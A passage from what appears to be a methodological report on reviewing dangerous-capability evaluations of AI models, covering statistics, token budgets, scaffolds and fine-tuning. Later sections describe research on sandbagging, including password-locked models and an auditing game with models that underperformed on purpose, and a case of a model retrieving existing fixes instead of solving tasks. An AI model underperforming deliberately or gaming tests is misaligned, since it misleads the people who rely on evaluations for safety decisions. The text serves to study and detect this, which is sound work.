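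Some environments don't run at all. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. A reviewer who used all 500 would be running a slightly different test. Faulty tasks and graders are a larger problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken.

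Repetition helps with some of these sources and not with others. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) treats the score on a task as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer. Random token choices and server load raise the score in some runs and lower it in others, so their effects average out. A memory limit or a faulty grader shifts the score in the same direction in every run. If the reviewer's machines have more memory than the developer's, twenty repeats will give a precise measurement of a difference that the scaffold did not cause.

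### Variation between tasks and variation between runs

Scores also depend on which tasks the testers chose. Another 40 cyber tasks of the same kind would have given the developer a different score, even if the model behaved identically in every run. But a reviewer who reuses the developer's tasks avoids this uncertainty, so only the variation between runs matters for the comparison.

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model solves task *i* in one attempt. The variance of the total score between runs on the same tasks is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). A task adds the most to this sum, ¼, when the model solves it half the time, and nothing when the model always or never solves it.

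Suppose the developer's model always solves 4 of the 40 tasks, solves another 12 half the time, and never solves the other 24. Its expected score is 4 + 6 = 10. Only the 12 coin-flip tasks make the score vary between runs, so the variance is 12 × ¼ = 3 and the standard deviation is √3, or about 1.7 tasks.

Many testers would use the binomial formula instead. It treats all 40 tasks as if the model had the same 25% chance on each, which gives a variance of 40 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 7.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.7 tasks. The extra 4.5 in the variance comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, which would matter only if someone drew new tasks.

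The variance of the gap between two single runs is the sum of the runs' variances. If the reviewer's set-up is no better than the developer's, the standard deviation of the gap is √6, or about 2.4 tasks, so a gap of 5 tasks is about 2.0 standard deviations. The binomial formula is wrong here. It gives a standard deviation of about 3.9 tasks, which makes the gap only 1.3 standard deviations and would lead a reviewer to dismiss a result that deserves a second look. The result is still borderline, because by exact calculation two equally good set-ups would differ by 5 or more tasks, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

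The difference between the formulas shows up in measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues, where the binomial formula predicts about twice the standard deviation they observed. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% over ten runs of 500 problems, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points, while the formula predicts 2.1. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points compared with a predicted 2.2.

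NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. In NIST's tests of language models on a set of science questions, the usual error bars were much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, agrees that only variation between runs matters for a fixed set, but warns that most people want to know the ability behind the score, so they must also account for variation from the choice of questions.

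The variance a reviewer should use depends on the claim. Run-to-run variance is enough if the claim is that the new scaffold beats the developer's on these 40 tasks, or if the developer has defined its threshold as a number of tasks on this suite. If the reviewer claims that the scaffold would help in cyber attacks generally, the variance between tasks counts too, and the 40 tasks may provide less information than 40 independent ones would. Miller found that on reading benchmarks with several questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping could triple the standard error. Results on ten tasks set in the same simulated network might be just as correlated.

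Repeating each task makes the comparison on a fixed set much more precise. With five attempts per task, the standard deviation of the average score falls from 1.7 tasks to 1.7/√5, or about 0.8. If both sides did this and their averages were still 10 and 15, the gap would be more than four times the standard deviation of the difference, which is too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

Five attempts at 40 tasks are not the same as 200 tasks, though. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent. In the example, pooling gives an error that is too large for one claim and too small for the other:

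| Standard deviation of the score, in tasks | One run | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same 40 tasks again | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Simple binomial formula, pooling all attempts | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| A new set of 40 similar tasks | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The probabilities *p*ᵢ are unknown in practice, so the reviewer has to estimate the variance from repeated runs. If the model solves a task *c* times in *K* attempts, that task's estimated contribution to the variance is *c*(*K* − *c*) / (*K*(*K* − 1)), and the reviewer adds up these contributions over all tasks. A single run (*K* = 1) gives no estimate, so if a developer reports a score from only one run, the reviewer can't tell how much that score would vary between runs without repeating the developer's test.

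The estimate for a single task stays rough even after many attempts. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* shows results from 64 attempts per question. If the model gets a question right half the time, 64 attempts still leave a 95% interval of about 12 percentage points on either side. The total over 40 tasks is far more certain, because the errors on separate tasks partly cancel.

### How many runs a comparison needs

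The number of runs needed depends on the smallest gap the reviewer wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, each side of the comparison needs about 16*σ*²/*δ*² runs, where *σ* is the run-to-run standard deviation. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that on their own benchmark, where the typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, detecting an improvement of 5 points takes 2 runs per side, 2 points takes 9, and 1 point takes 36.

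Dangerous capability suites often have far fewer than 500 tasks, so noise is a larger share of the score. In the 40-task example, 1.7 tasks is more than 4 points. By the same formula, detecting a true gap of 5 tasks takes 2 runs per side, a gap of 3 takes 6, a gap of 2 takes 12, and a gap of 1 takes 48. For long agent tasks, 48 runs may be impractical. A reviewer who can afford only a few runs should say in advance that they cannot detect a gap of one or two tasks. Otherwise, readers may take "no significant difference" to mean that the developer's elicitation was as good as the reviewer's.

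Chance variation matters most when a reviewer tries many set-ups. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on four scientific tasks, varying the instructions, reasoning, time limits and model size across 432 configurations. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores was still between repeated runs of the same configuration. The models were open and had 5 to 20 minutes per task, so the share may well be different for a frontier model working for hours. But a reviewer who tries each of many set-ups once would probably be ranking them largely by luck.

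Comparing the two sides task by task requires no extra testing and makes the test more sensitive, because it removes the effect of some tasks being hard for every set-up. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that get about half right, an ordinary comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

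A reviewer with one run from each side can use the sign test, setting aside the tasks on which both sides got the same result and checking how evenly the rest split. Suppose the reviewer solved the 10 tasks that the developer solved and 5 more. All five disagreements favour the reviewer, and a split that lopsided, in either direction, has about a 6% chance of happening by luck. If the reviewer instead solved 10 tasks that the developer missed, and missed 5 that the developer solved, the totals could still be 15 and 10, but a split at least that uneven, in either direction, happens by luck about 30% of the time. The reviewer can't tell these two cases apart if the developer publishes only its total.

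Repeated runs can give strong evidence on a single task, even though the total score might rise by only one task, which looks like noise. For example, the developer's set-up might fail a task in all ten runs while the reviewer's solves it in all five. If the set-ups were equally good, the chance that all five successes in the fifteen runs would be the reviewer's is 1 in 3,003. If the evaluation has 40 tasks, the chance of seeing this on any of them is still only about 1.3%.

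### Repeated attempts and lucky winners

Sometimes a gap is real and repeatable but comes only from counting attempts differently. With the 40 tasks above, the model's expected score is 10 with one attempt per task. If a task counts as solved when any of four attempts succeeds (pass@4), the expected score is 4 + 12 × (1 − ½⁴), or about 15. So the reviewer's 15 might be what the developer's own scaffold would score with three more attempts per task.

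The size of the effect depends on how often the model solves a task. If it succeeds 10% of the time, one team can truthfully report that it mostly fails the task at pass@1, while another reports that it mostly solves the task at pass@10. Bjarnason and colleagues found the same effect across a whole benchmark. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on the first attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. They recommend publishing all three kinds of figure.

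Developers score repeated attempts in different ways. The Future of Life Institute found reports that used pass@12 for cyber tasks, often pass@1 for tests of AI self-improvement, and "consensus@32" for multiple-choice biology questions. In consensus@32, the model answers each question 32 times and its most common answer is scored. This pushes the pass rate on each question towards 0% or 100%. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time will nearly always pass it, and a model that gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time will nearly always fail. A reviewer who asked each question only once could therefore get a higher or lower score with no difference in elicitation.

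Extra attempts can still be legitimate elicitation for exploit tasks, but both scores then need the same *k*. If the developer has kept the results of all its runs, the reviewer can calculate the developer's pass@*k* without new runs. For a task solved *c* times in *m* runs, pass@*k* is the chance that *k* of those runs, chosen at random, include at least one success. A task solved once in ten runs scores 50% at pass@5.

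If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 failures and no successes. If a model fails all ten runs of each of the 24 hardest tasks, those 240 failures put its average success rate below about 1.2%. But its rate on any one of those tasks could be much higher than the average, and an attacker may need only that task.

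A reviewer can also gain tasks by luck by reporting only the best of several scaffolds. Suppose the reviewer tries five scaffolds on the 40 test tasks, and all five are exactly as good as the developer's. Each scaffold would solve 10 tasks on average, but the highest of the five scores would average about 12. The chance of scoring at least 5 tasks more than a single developer run rises from about 3% to about 11%. The reviewer can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on the practice tasks, or by running the winner again on the test tasks and reporting only the new score.

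Developers can make the same mistake. If a developer tests five equally good set-ups that each average 10, the best result might be 12 by chance. If it reports that 12, a faithful re-run will average 10, and the developer will look as if it inflated its score. A developer that wanted a low score could run one set-up five times and report the worst result, which would average about 8.

METR advises using the best-performing version of a model or scaffold, which can select a version that scored well by chance. This error is cautious when a developer wants to show that its model is safe, because it makes the model look slightly more capable than it is. But it also favours a reviewer's accusation that the developer's elicitation was weak, so the reviewer needs a stricter procedure.

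### Finding the cause in the transcripts

Once the reviewer has ruled out chance, the next step is to look at the tasks that only one side solved. The developer's failed transcripts on those tasks often show what went wrong. If the model kept hitting a bug in a tool that works in the reviewer's scaffold, weak elicitation is the likely cause. If the model found the flag but the scorer rejected it, the gap comes from scoring. If the developer's failed runs look like the reviewer's own failed runs, with a sensible method that didn't happen to work, the reviewer should recheck the statistics.

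The guidelines from METR give the most detailed procedure for this reading. METR had not confirmed by experiment that its three types of failure are natural groups, but they come with fairly specific rules:

| Type of failure | How to recognise it | On the practice tasks | On the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An attentive person with no expert knowledge could spot and correct it, and one fix works for nearly all tasks | Fix it | Fix it and re-run, correct it by hand and continue, or count the run as a success |
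| Tradeoff | There is an obvious fix for this task, which might do harm on others | Fix at least the five most important kinds, or decide to treat it as spurious | Leave it as a failure, unless the tester decided to treat it as spurious |
| Real | There is no obvious fix | Make a good-faith effort to fix it | Leave it as a failure |

Many spurious failures come from habits a model picked up from its main use as a chat assistant. It may do half the task and suggest that somebody else finish it, wait for an approval that nobody will give, or wrongly state that it cannot use the internet. Others occur because the model lacks a general fact, such as today's date, that one sentence in every prompt would supply. METR also lists faults outside the model, such as a website that blocks automated visitors or a queue for the model so long that a live connection expires.

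One of METR's tests separates a model's habits from its real limits by checking whether its errors all go in the same direction. If a model always assumes a task should be easier than it is, an instruction or a little training can probably correct the bias. If it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a method will use, METR counts the poor judgement as a real failure. This resembles the statistical distinction between a shift and noise, but it applies to the model's decisions, not its score.

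The two kinds of evidence can seem to conflict when results on a task are very uneven. In one office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. The paper attributes such swings to early decisions that sent runs down different paths, and finds the largest swings on complex tasks that involve several applications. METR's guidelines, by contrast, treat very uneven results on one task as a sign that the task or the elicitation may be faulty.

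Both readings can be right. A model that reaches 0.80 once without cheating has most of the skill the task needs, and a better scaffold might stop it from going wrong early in other runs. So a reviewer should look at the variation between runs as well as the average, because the tasks that a model solves some of the time are the most promising for further elicitation. A model that gets the same low score every time probably has one persistent problem that a transcript will show. A Doubao model, for example, scored 0.10 on this task three times.

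Differences in how much compute runs need can also look like random failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures three kinds of consistency between runs: whether the agent succeeds, which steps it takes, and how much compute it uses. If the tokens needed for a task vary widely, a fixed budget will cut off some runs and let others finish. A larger budget would turn most of the cut-off runs into successes. A reviewer can check this by counting how many failed runs ended at the limit.

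METR's other red flags are in the pattern of results across tasks. When tasks have known difficulty levels, a model should solve nearly all the easy ones and almost none of the hardest, with a smooth decline in between. Successes on very hard tasks may mean the model can guess the answer, and a much higher score on one task than on similar ones may mean somebody misjudged its difficulty.

### Re-running failures, and checking the log

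Fixing spurious failures can bias the score, a problem METR's rules do not mention. Suppose a tester finds a minor bug and re-runs only the failed tasks, but the bug had not affected any result. In the 40-task example, the model fails about 6 of the 12 coin-flip tasks on the first run and solves about 3 of those on the second. The score rises from 10 to 13, the same as pass@2. If the tester instead re-runs only the successes, suspecting that some were undeserved, the model loses about 3 of them and the score falls to 7.

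A difference of six tasks can therefore come from a choice about which runs to repeat. METR's rule is that exclusions and re-runs must not lower the total. This guards against the more dangerous error, because a score of 7 would support an unjustified claim of inability. METR is also stricter about overturning successes than failures. It recommends changing and re-running a task only if a clear bug made it differ from its specification, or if new human tests show that it has become significantly easier.

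The safest approach for a reviewer who compares scores is to re-run every attempt that the bug could have affected, whether it succeeded or failed, and to do the same for the developer's runs. If the reviewer re-ran only their own failed attempts, their score would be higher than the developer's even with an identical set-up.

A third party can check the whole process without running the model. Under METR's guidelines, the testers write a summary for each run that they count as a failure, describing what happened and why. The third party reads these against the transcripts and confirms that each failure is either real or a tradeoff. The testers must also have an acceptable reason for leaving it unfixed:

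- The failure did not appear on the practice tasks.
- It is a real failure that they tried to fix on the practice tasks without success.
- It is a tradeoff that they fixed on the practice tasks, but the fix did not carry over.
- They had already dealt with the five largest sources of failure on the practice tasks, and this one remained.

This check depends on testers labelling failures accurately. A tester who wants to stop early can label a spurious failure as real, particularly in biology, where a wrong answer caused by a vague prompt may look much like one caused by the model's lack of knowledge. METR's description of a spurious failure suggests a way to test the labels. If attentive people without expert knowledge can recognise these failures, two such readers who have not seen the testers' summaries should mostly agree on which failures are spurious. Where both readers mark a failure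 as spurious and the testers marked it as real, the task is worth running again.

The testers also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR doesn't expect them to rule out every possibility, and notes that another team trying 100 strategies might find one with large gains within a week. It suggests having another team test the declaration afterwards. That team would need to be especially careful not to mistake luck for better elicitation, because in the 40-task example, the best of 100 set-ups no better than the developer's would score about 14 by chance.

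The reviewer has to read their own successes as critically as the developer's failures. A large gap that appears in every repeat may still have nothing to do with the capability being tested. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, built an agent to read transcripts from SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of the successful runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max, the model had retrieved the existing fix for the bug instead of working one out. When Cursor sealed off the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor competes in this market, but the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

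If a reviewer's scaffold has web access and the developer's did not, the extra successes might be of this kind. Whether they count depends on the harm being tested for. An attacker may also look up published exploits, so a model that finds and applies one could be dangerous, but a test of whether a model can discover unknown flaws is meant to measure a different ability. The model's own account of its work isn't enough to decide this. Anthropic's engineers distinguish the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the system at the end of a run. In their example, an agent tells the user it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

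## Controlled experiments on scaffolds, budgets and fine-tuning

A reviewer who finds a gap between two scores has to work out what caused it. Researchers can also test a possible cause directly by keeping the model fixed, changing one part of the elicitation and measuring how much the score changes. In some experiments, they plant a hidden ability in a model, so they know it is there and can check which methods bring it out.

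### Larger budgets

Most of the evidence is about budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, all with the same simple scaffold, on five benchmarks covering software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at every task, with a cap of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. The count includes text the model re-reads at each step, so long runs use tokens quickly.

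They added earlier UK AISI data on two cyber tests. Ten models attempted a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens.

For each attempt, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it reached its best result. On a pass-or-fail task, this gives the score at every budget up to the cap from a single set of runs:

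*F*(*t*) = (attempts that succeed within *t* tokens) / (all attempts).

A developer that stops its runs at a budget *B* reports *F*(*B*). Since *F* never falls as *t* grows, the same scaffold should do at least as well with more tokens, apart from chance. If *F* is still rising at *B*, the cap is probably cutting off attempts that would have succeeded, so *F*(*B*) is a lower bound on what this scaffold can achieve, even with the same prompt and tools. If *F* has levelled off, more tokens will add little with this scaffold, but a better scaffold might still improve the result.

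OpenAI cites a gain of up to 59% on UK AISI's cyber ranges, which came from a curve that was still rising at the cap of 100 million tokens. Such curves are based on few runs. In UK AISI's tests on The Last Ones, each model had only 5 to 10 runs with more than 10 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16.

A model's success rate can appear to have levelled off while it is still rising. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests run with Irregular, a company that also evaluates models' cyber skills. Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. UK AISI gives the example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points for each. If the threshold were 20%, the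 model would cross it at about 14 million tokens. The last million tokens, from 49 to 50 million, would add less than 0.2 points, so a tester who looked only at those would conclude that the model had reached its limit.

A better test compares the score at the cap with the score at half the cap. McFadyen and colleagues do this, expressing the difference as a gain per tenfold increase in tokens and calling growth weak if that gain is below one percentage point. By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, and so were three of the five on The Last Ones at 100 million. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps.

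Low token caps reduce scores most on long tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any tested agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person takes. Across 289 software and cyber tasks, the tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

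If a developer defines its threshold by task length, the token cap can determine whether a model reaches it. UK AISI estimated how long a cyber task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the most capable recent models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and about 14 hours with 50 million. A developer that tested only with the smaller budget could honestly report a length that is too short by a factor of about seven.

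Cost is a weak reason to set a low token cap, at least on capture-the-flag tasks. UK AISI's runs with a 50 million token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Some of Irregular's harder challenges cost more, at nearly $100 per run.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which starts high, falls as longer runs begin to succeed, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail. UK AISI recommends looking for the lowest point. That is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can miss the hardest tasks. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed within a $4 budget and 12% within $10. If every attempt spends its full budget, the cost per success rises from $40 to $83, so following this rule means choosing the smaller budget and missing the late successes.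 About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, and a well-funded attacker might be interested in those tasks. UK AISI is now working on "minimum informative budgets", which it finds by checking whether the hardest task a model can solve has stopped getting harder as the budget grows.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of the cost of security agents, argues that budget comparisons are most credible when researchers impose the lower budget afterwards on the same completed runs. A reviewer can do this with the developer's own test by running the developer's scaffold once with a large token cap, then calculating the score at the developer's cap. If that score matches the reported one, the reviewer has reproduced the developer's result, and any further rise comes from the larger budget alone. This works only if the model does not know its limit,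 because a model told that it has 2 million tokens may plan its work differently from one told that it has 50 million.

### Where extra tokens add little

The gains outside cyber varied widely. The table gives the average gain McFadyen and colleagues found between the usual published budget for each benchmark and their own cap. Where published budgets covered a range, they used its upper end as the starting point. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

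| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Cap in the experiment | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
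| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench's overall gain looks small only because its usual budget is already close to the cap. For each tenfold increase in budget, it gains almost as much as FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens. UK AISI's summary of the same research reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens. Both figures are valid but start from different budgets, and the relevant starting point for a review is the budget the developer used. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks, because it comes from only twelve tasks and the gain varied by about 11 points between models.

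A model that exhausts its token budget won't necessarily do better with a larger one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated a range of token limits for two agents. One of them, Model E, regularly hit its limit, but a much larger budget barely improved its success rate on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. The model may have been using its tokens unproductively. Counting the runs that ended at the limit is therefore only a first check on whether the limit was too low, and the reviewer also has to read those runs to see whether they were making progress.

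On the same benchmark, *Beyond Success Rate* found that success did rise with both money and tokens. The results probably disagree because the studies tested different models. UK AISI reports that until recently, many models levelled off early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Since about November 2025, the newest models have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. If differences between models do explain the disagreement, a developer cannot justify a small budget for a new model by showing that its previous model's success levelled off.

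How much extra spending helps also depends on the type of task. *Beyond Success Rate* also tested agents on BOTS v1, a set of defensive security tasks. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the best score at a lower cost, and runs that spent more did not necessarily do better. UK AISI suggests that tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and help little where feedback is weak or absent.

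This would explain the flat HealthBench curve, and many biology tests have the same question-and-answer form. But McFadyen and colleagues say the curve could also reflect a poorly suited scaffold or a judge that stops rewarding better answers. A developer may be right to expect little gain from extra tokens on a biology test, but would still have to measure the curve on that test.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

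A tester with a fixed token budget can use it on one long attempt or divide it between several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the tokens raised the share of questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, where they counted a score above the median as a success, the share rose from 50% to 78%. On the two software benchmarks and FrontierMath, it rose by only 3 to 6 points, and only when the total budget was close to the cap. With smaller budgets, one long attempt did better on these three benchmarks.

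Newer models gained less from the split. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one. Reporting pass@10 instead of pass@1 therefore does not guarantee that a developer elicited more capability, since ten attempts of only a few hundred thousand tokens each may all be too short.

The researchers also varied the feedback the model received after each answer. In one condition, the software reported whether the answer was correct. In the other, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated tries added 25 points with feedback on correctness and 9 without. A novice with a virology question gets no such feedback, so the score with feedback would overstate what the novice could get out of the model. The score without feedback is also generous, because it counts correct answers that the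 model later abandons. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

An attacker can also spend money on improving the agent before the attack. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) let a simulated adversary divide a computing budget between adapting the agent in advance and running it on the tasks. On InterCode CTF, a set of capture-the-flag problems, the best combinations improved performance by more than 40% for less than $36. With small budgets, most of the risk came from changes made while the agent was running, such as repeated attempts, which are usually possible only when a failed attempt doesn't interfere with the next. A reviewer simulating a lone hacker could afford to repeat this kind of experiment for every scaffold under review.

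### Changing the scaffold

Scaffold experiments are harder to interpret than budget experiments because a new scaffold usually changes several things at once. UK AISI and Irregular raised the budget and also gave the models a form of compaction, which replaces the older part of a long run with a summary. Without compaction, a model fills its context window long before it has used 50 million tokens. UK AISI says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Since all its models had the same type of scaffold and the newer ones gained more, at least part of the effect depends on the model.

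OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 does better with compaction. This comparison isolates the scaffold's effect better, because the model stayed the same. OpenAI concludes that a scaffold without compaction would under-elicit some models. To separate the gain from compaction from the gain from more tokens, a reviewer would need runs with and without compaction, each at a small and a large token budget. If scores don't rise with a larger budget in a scaffold without compaction, that is little evidence that the model has reached its limit.

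OpenAI also cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers, switching to Anthropic's Claude Code changed both the score and the cost. A reviewer who swaps scaffolds should therefore compare results at equal cost as well as equal numbers of attempts. Anyone can buy coding agents like Claude Code, so the set-ups available to a misuser include the developer's own product.

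McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound because they tested only one plain scaffold. Branching search strategies, or a separate program that checks answers, could have improved performance further. With a record of failed methods, like the one UK AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments calls for, a reviewer could check whether a developer had already tried these.

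The set-up can also include human help. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging hundreds of automated runs is the wrong way to measure the most an agent can do. An agent may fail because a CAPTCHA or a rate limit blocks it, and nobody can fix that by hand hundreds of times. They had one agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded after a person stepped in once, when it had forgotten where it stored some login details. The work cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and most of the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

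An attacker would also step in when the model got stuck. A reviewer could run the two or three most worrying tasks with a person who clears obstacles but does not supply the skill under test. One success refutes the claim that the model cannot do the task with minor human help. It does not show how often the model would succeed, so Kapoor and colleagues suggest also reporting the success rate per dollar, or pass@k with a large *k*.

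### Recovering a hidden ability

In all these experiments, nobody knows the model's true limit. If a new scaffold raises a score from 30% to 45%, the limit might be 45% or it might be 85%. Researchers avoid this problem by using password-locked models, whose full ability they can measure by entering the password. They then test how much of that ability people can recover without the password.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested small models on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. They fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers. On the three tasks that call for long answers, 512 examples worked little better than four, and a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions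 required a few hundred examples. On explaining mistakes in code, the training recovered only part of the ability, regardless of the number of examples. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on other kinds.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. When the examples came from a weaker model and were not always correct, the locked model outperformed the weaker model but fell short of its own full ability. When the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) still recovered most of the ability, unless the examples were too poor. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people who write the examples.

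*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest closer to a real review. Researchers from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and the other had to work out which ones. The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, change prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then 80 more in which it could also fine-tune the models.

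In the first phase, the reviewing team judged only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three ordinary models as sandbagging and missed one of the two real cases, code-named Cedar. The team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With fine-tuning, the team caught Cedar and cleared one ordinary model, but withdrew its correct suspicion of the other sandbagging model, Oak. It therefore judged two of the five correctly, which is still worse than chance. The rules rewarded confident verdicts, and the researchers think this probably led the team to exaggerate its confidence.

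Recovering the hidden ability went much better than detecting that a model had one. The table combines the contest results with the researchers' follow-up analysis.

| Method | The two underperforming models | The ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Unreliable: 8 points on Oak's weak task, and less on Cedar than on some ordinary models | Gains of similar size, some from irrelevant text |
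| Training the model not to refuse | No gain | No gain, and lower scores on most tasks |
| Training on one correct answer from a different task | Large gains on Cedar, almost none on Oak | Some gains, up to 10 points on the reference model |
| Training on one correct answer from the same task | Full recovery on both | Sometimes gains of about 10 points, and more on a simple game |

An example from a different task helped with Cedar but not with Oak because Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on a capture-the-flag suite. Fine-tuning a model on general programming therefore cannot show that it has no hidden cyber skill.

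Training against refusals failed in this experiment, though it had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training material much closer to the test. Using a helpful-only model keeps refusals from lowering a score, but this result suggests that a reviewer should not count on it to reveal abilities that a model hides in other ways.

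These results bear on *q*, the probability that a reviewer would find a set-up that crosses the threshold if one exists. Two underperforming models are far too few to estimate *q*, but they suggest that it depends heavily on the reviewers' access. Reviewers who could change only the prompt recovered little of the missing performance, while those who could fine-tune on the right task recovered all of it in the models they had time to train. During the contest they did not have time to train on tasks that involve tools, so they missed Oak. The later analysis showed that one example would have raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by about 35 points.

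### What fine-tuning would take in a review

To check an inability claim, a reviewer usually only needs to find out how well the model can do, not prove that it underperformed deliberately. If fine-tuning raises the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging, the increase is a false alarm for sandbagging, but it may reflect under-elicitation that the developer should have corrected. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the tested tasks as a precaution, since this corrects both sandbagging and under-elicitation.

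Fine-tuning can also teach a skill that the model did not have. Greenblatt and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with prompts. Asking a model to translate like a professional only draws on what it knows, but putting a whole French-English dictionary in the prompt supplies the skill. With training, the line between drawing out a skill and teaching it is also unclear. The password raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by 13 points, but training on one example raised it by about 35. In a simple board game with a predictable opponent, models could win by copying the moves in the example.

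The reviewing team also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test itself, so some of each gain may have been luck. In a real review, the reviewer should use practice tasks to supply the examples and choose the stage, then measure the final score on held-out tasks. They should also give the same training to a weaker model, as Taylor's team did, to see how much a model can learn from one example.

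Whether an evaluation should count skills taught to the model depends on who can teach them. If the public can download or fine-tune the model, a misuser can teach it too, so the higher score is the relevant one. OpenAI took this approach when it fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to test the worst case. If outsiders can only send prompts to a model on the developer's servers, the higher score is a cautious upper estimate of what they could get from it.

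The practical requirements are demanding:

- The reviewer needs the model's weights or a fine-tuning service from the developer that accepts dangerous material, which an ordinary customer account would not.
- Somebody has to supply correct answers. Taylor's team took them from a stronger model, but a reviewer of the most capable model in the world has no stronger one to ask.
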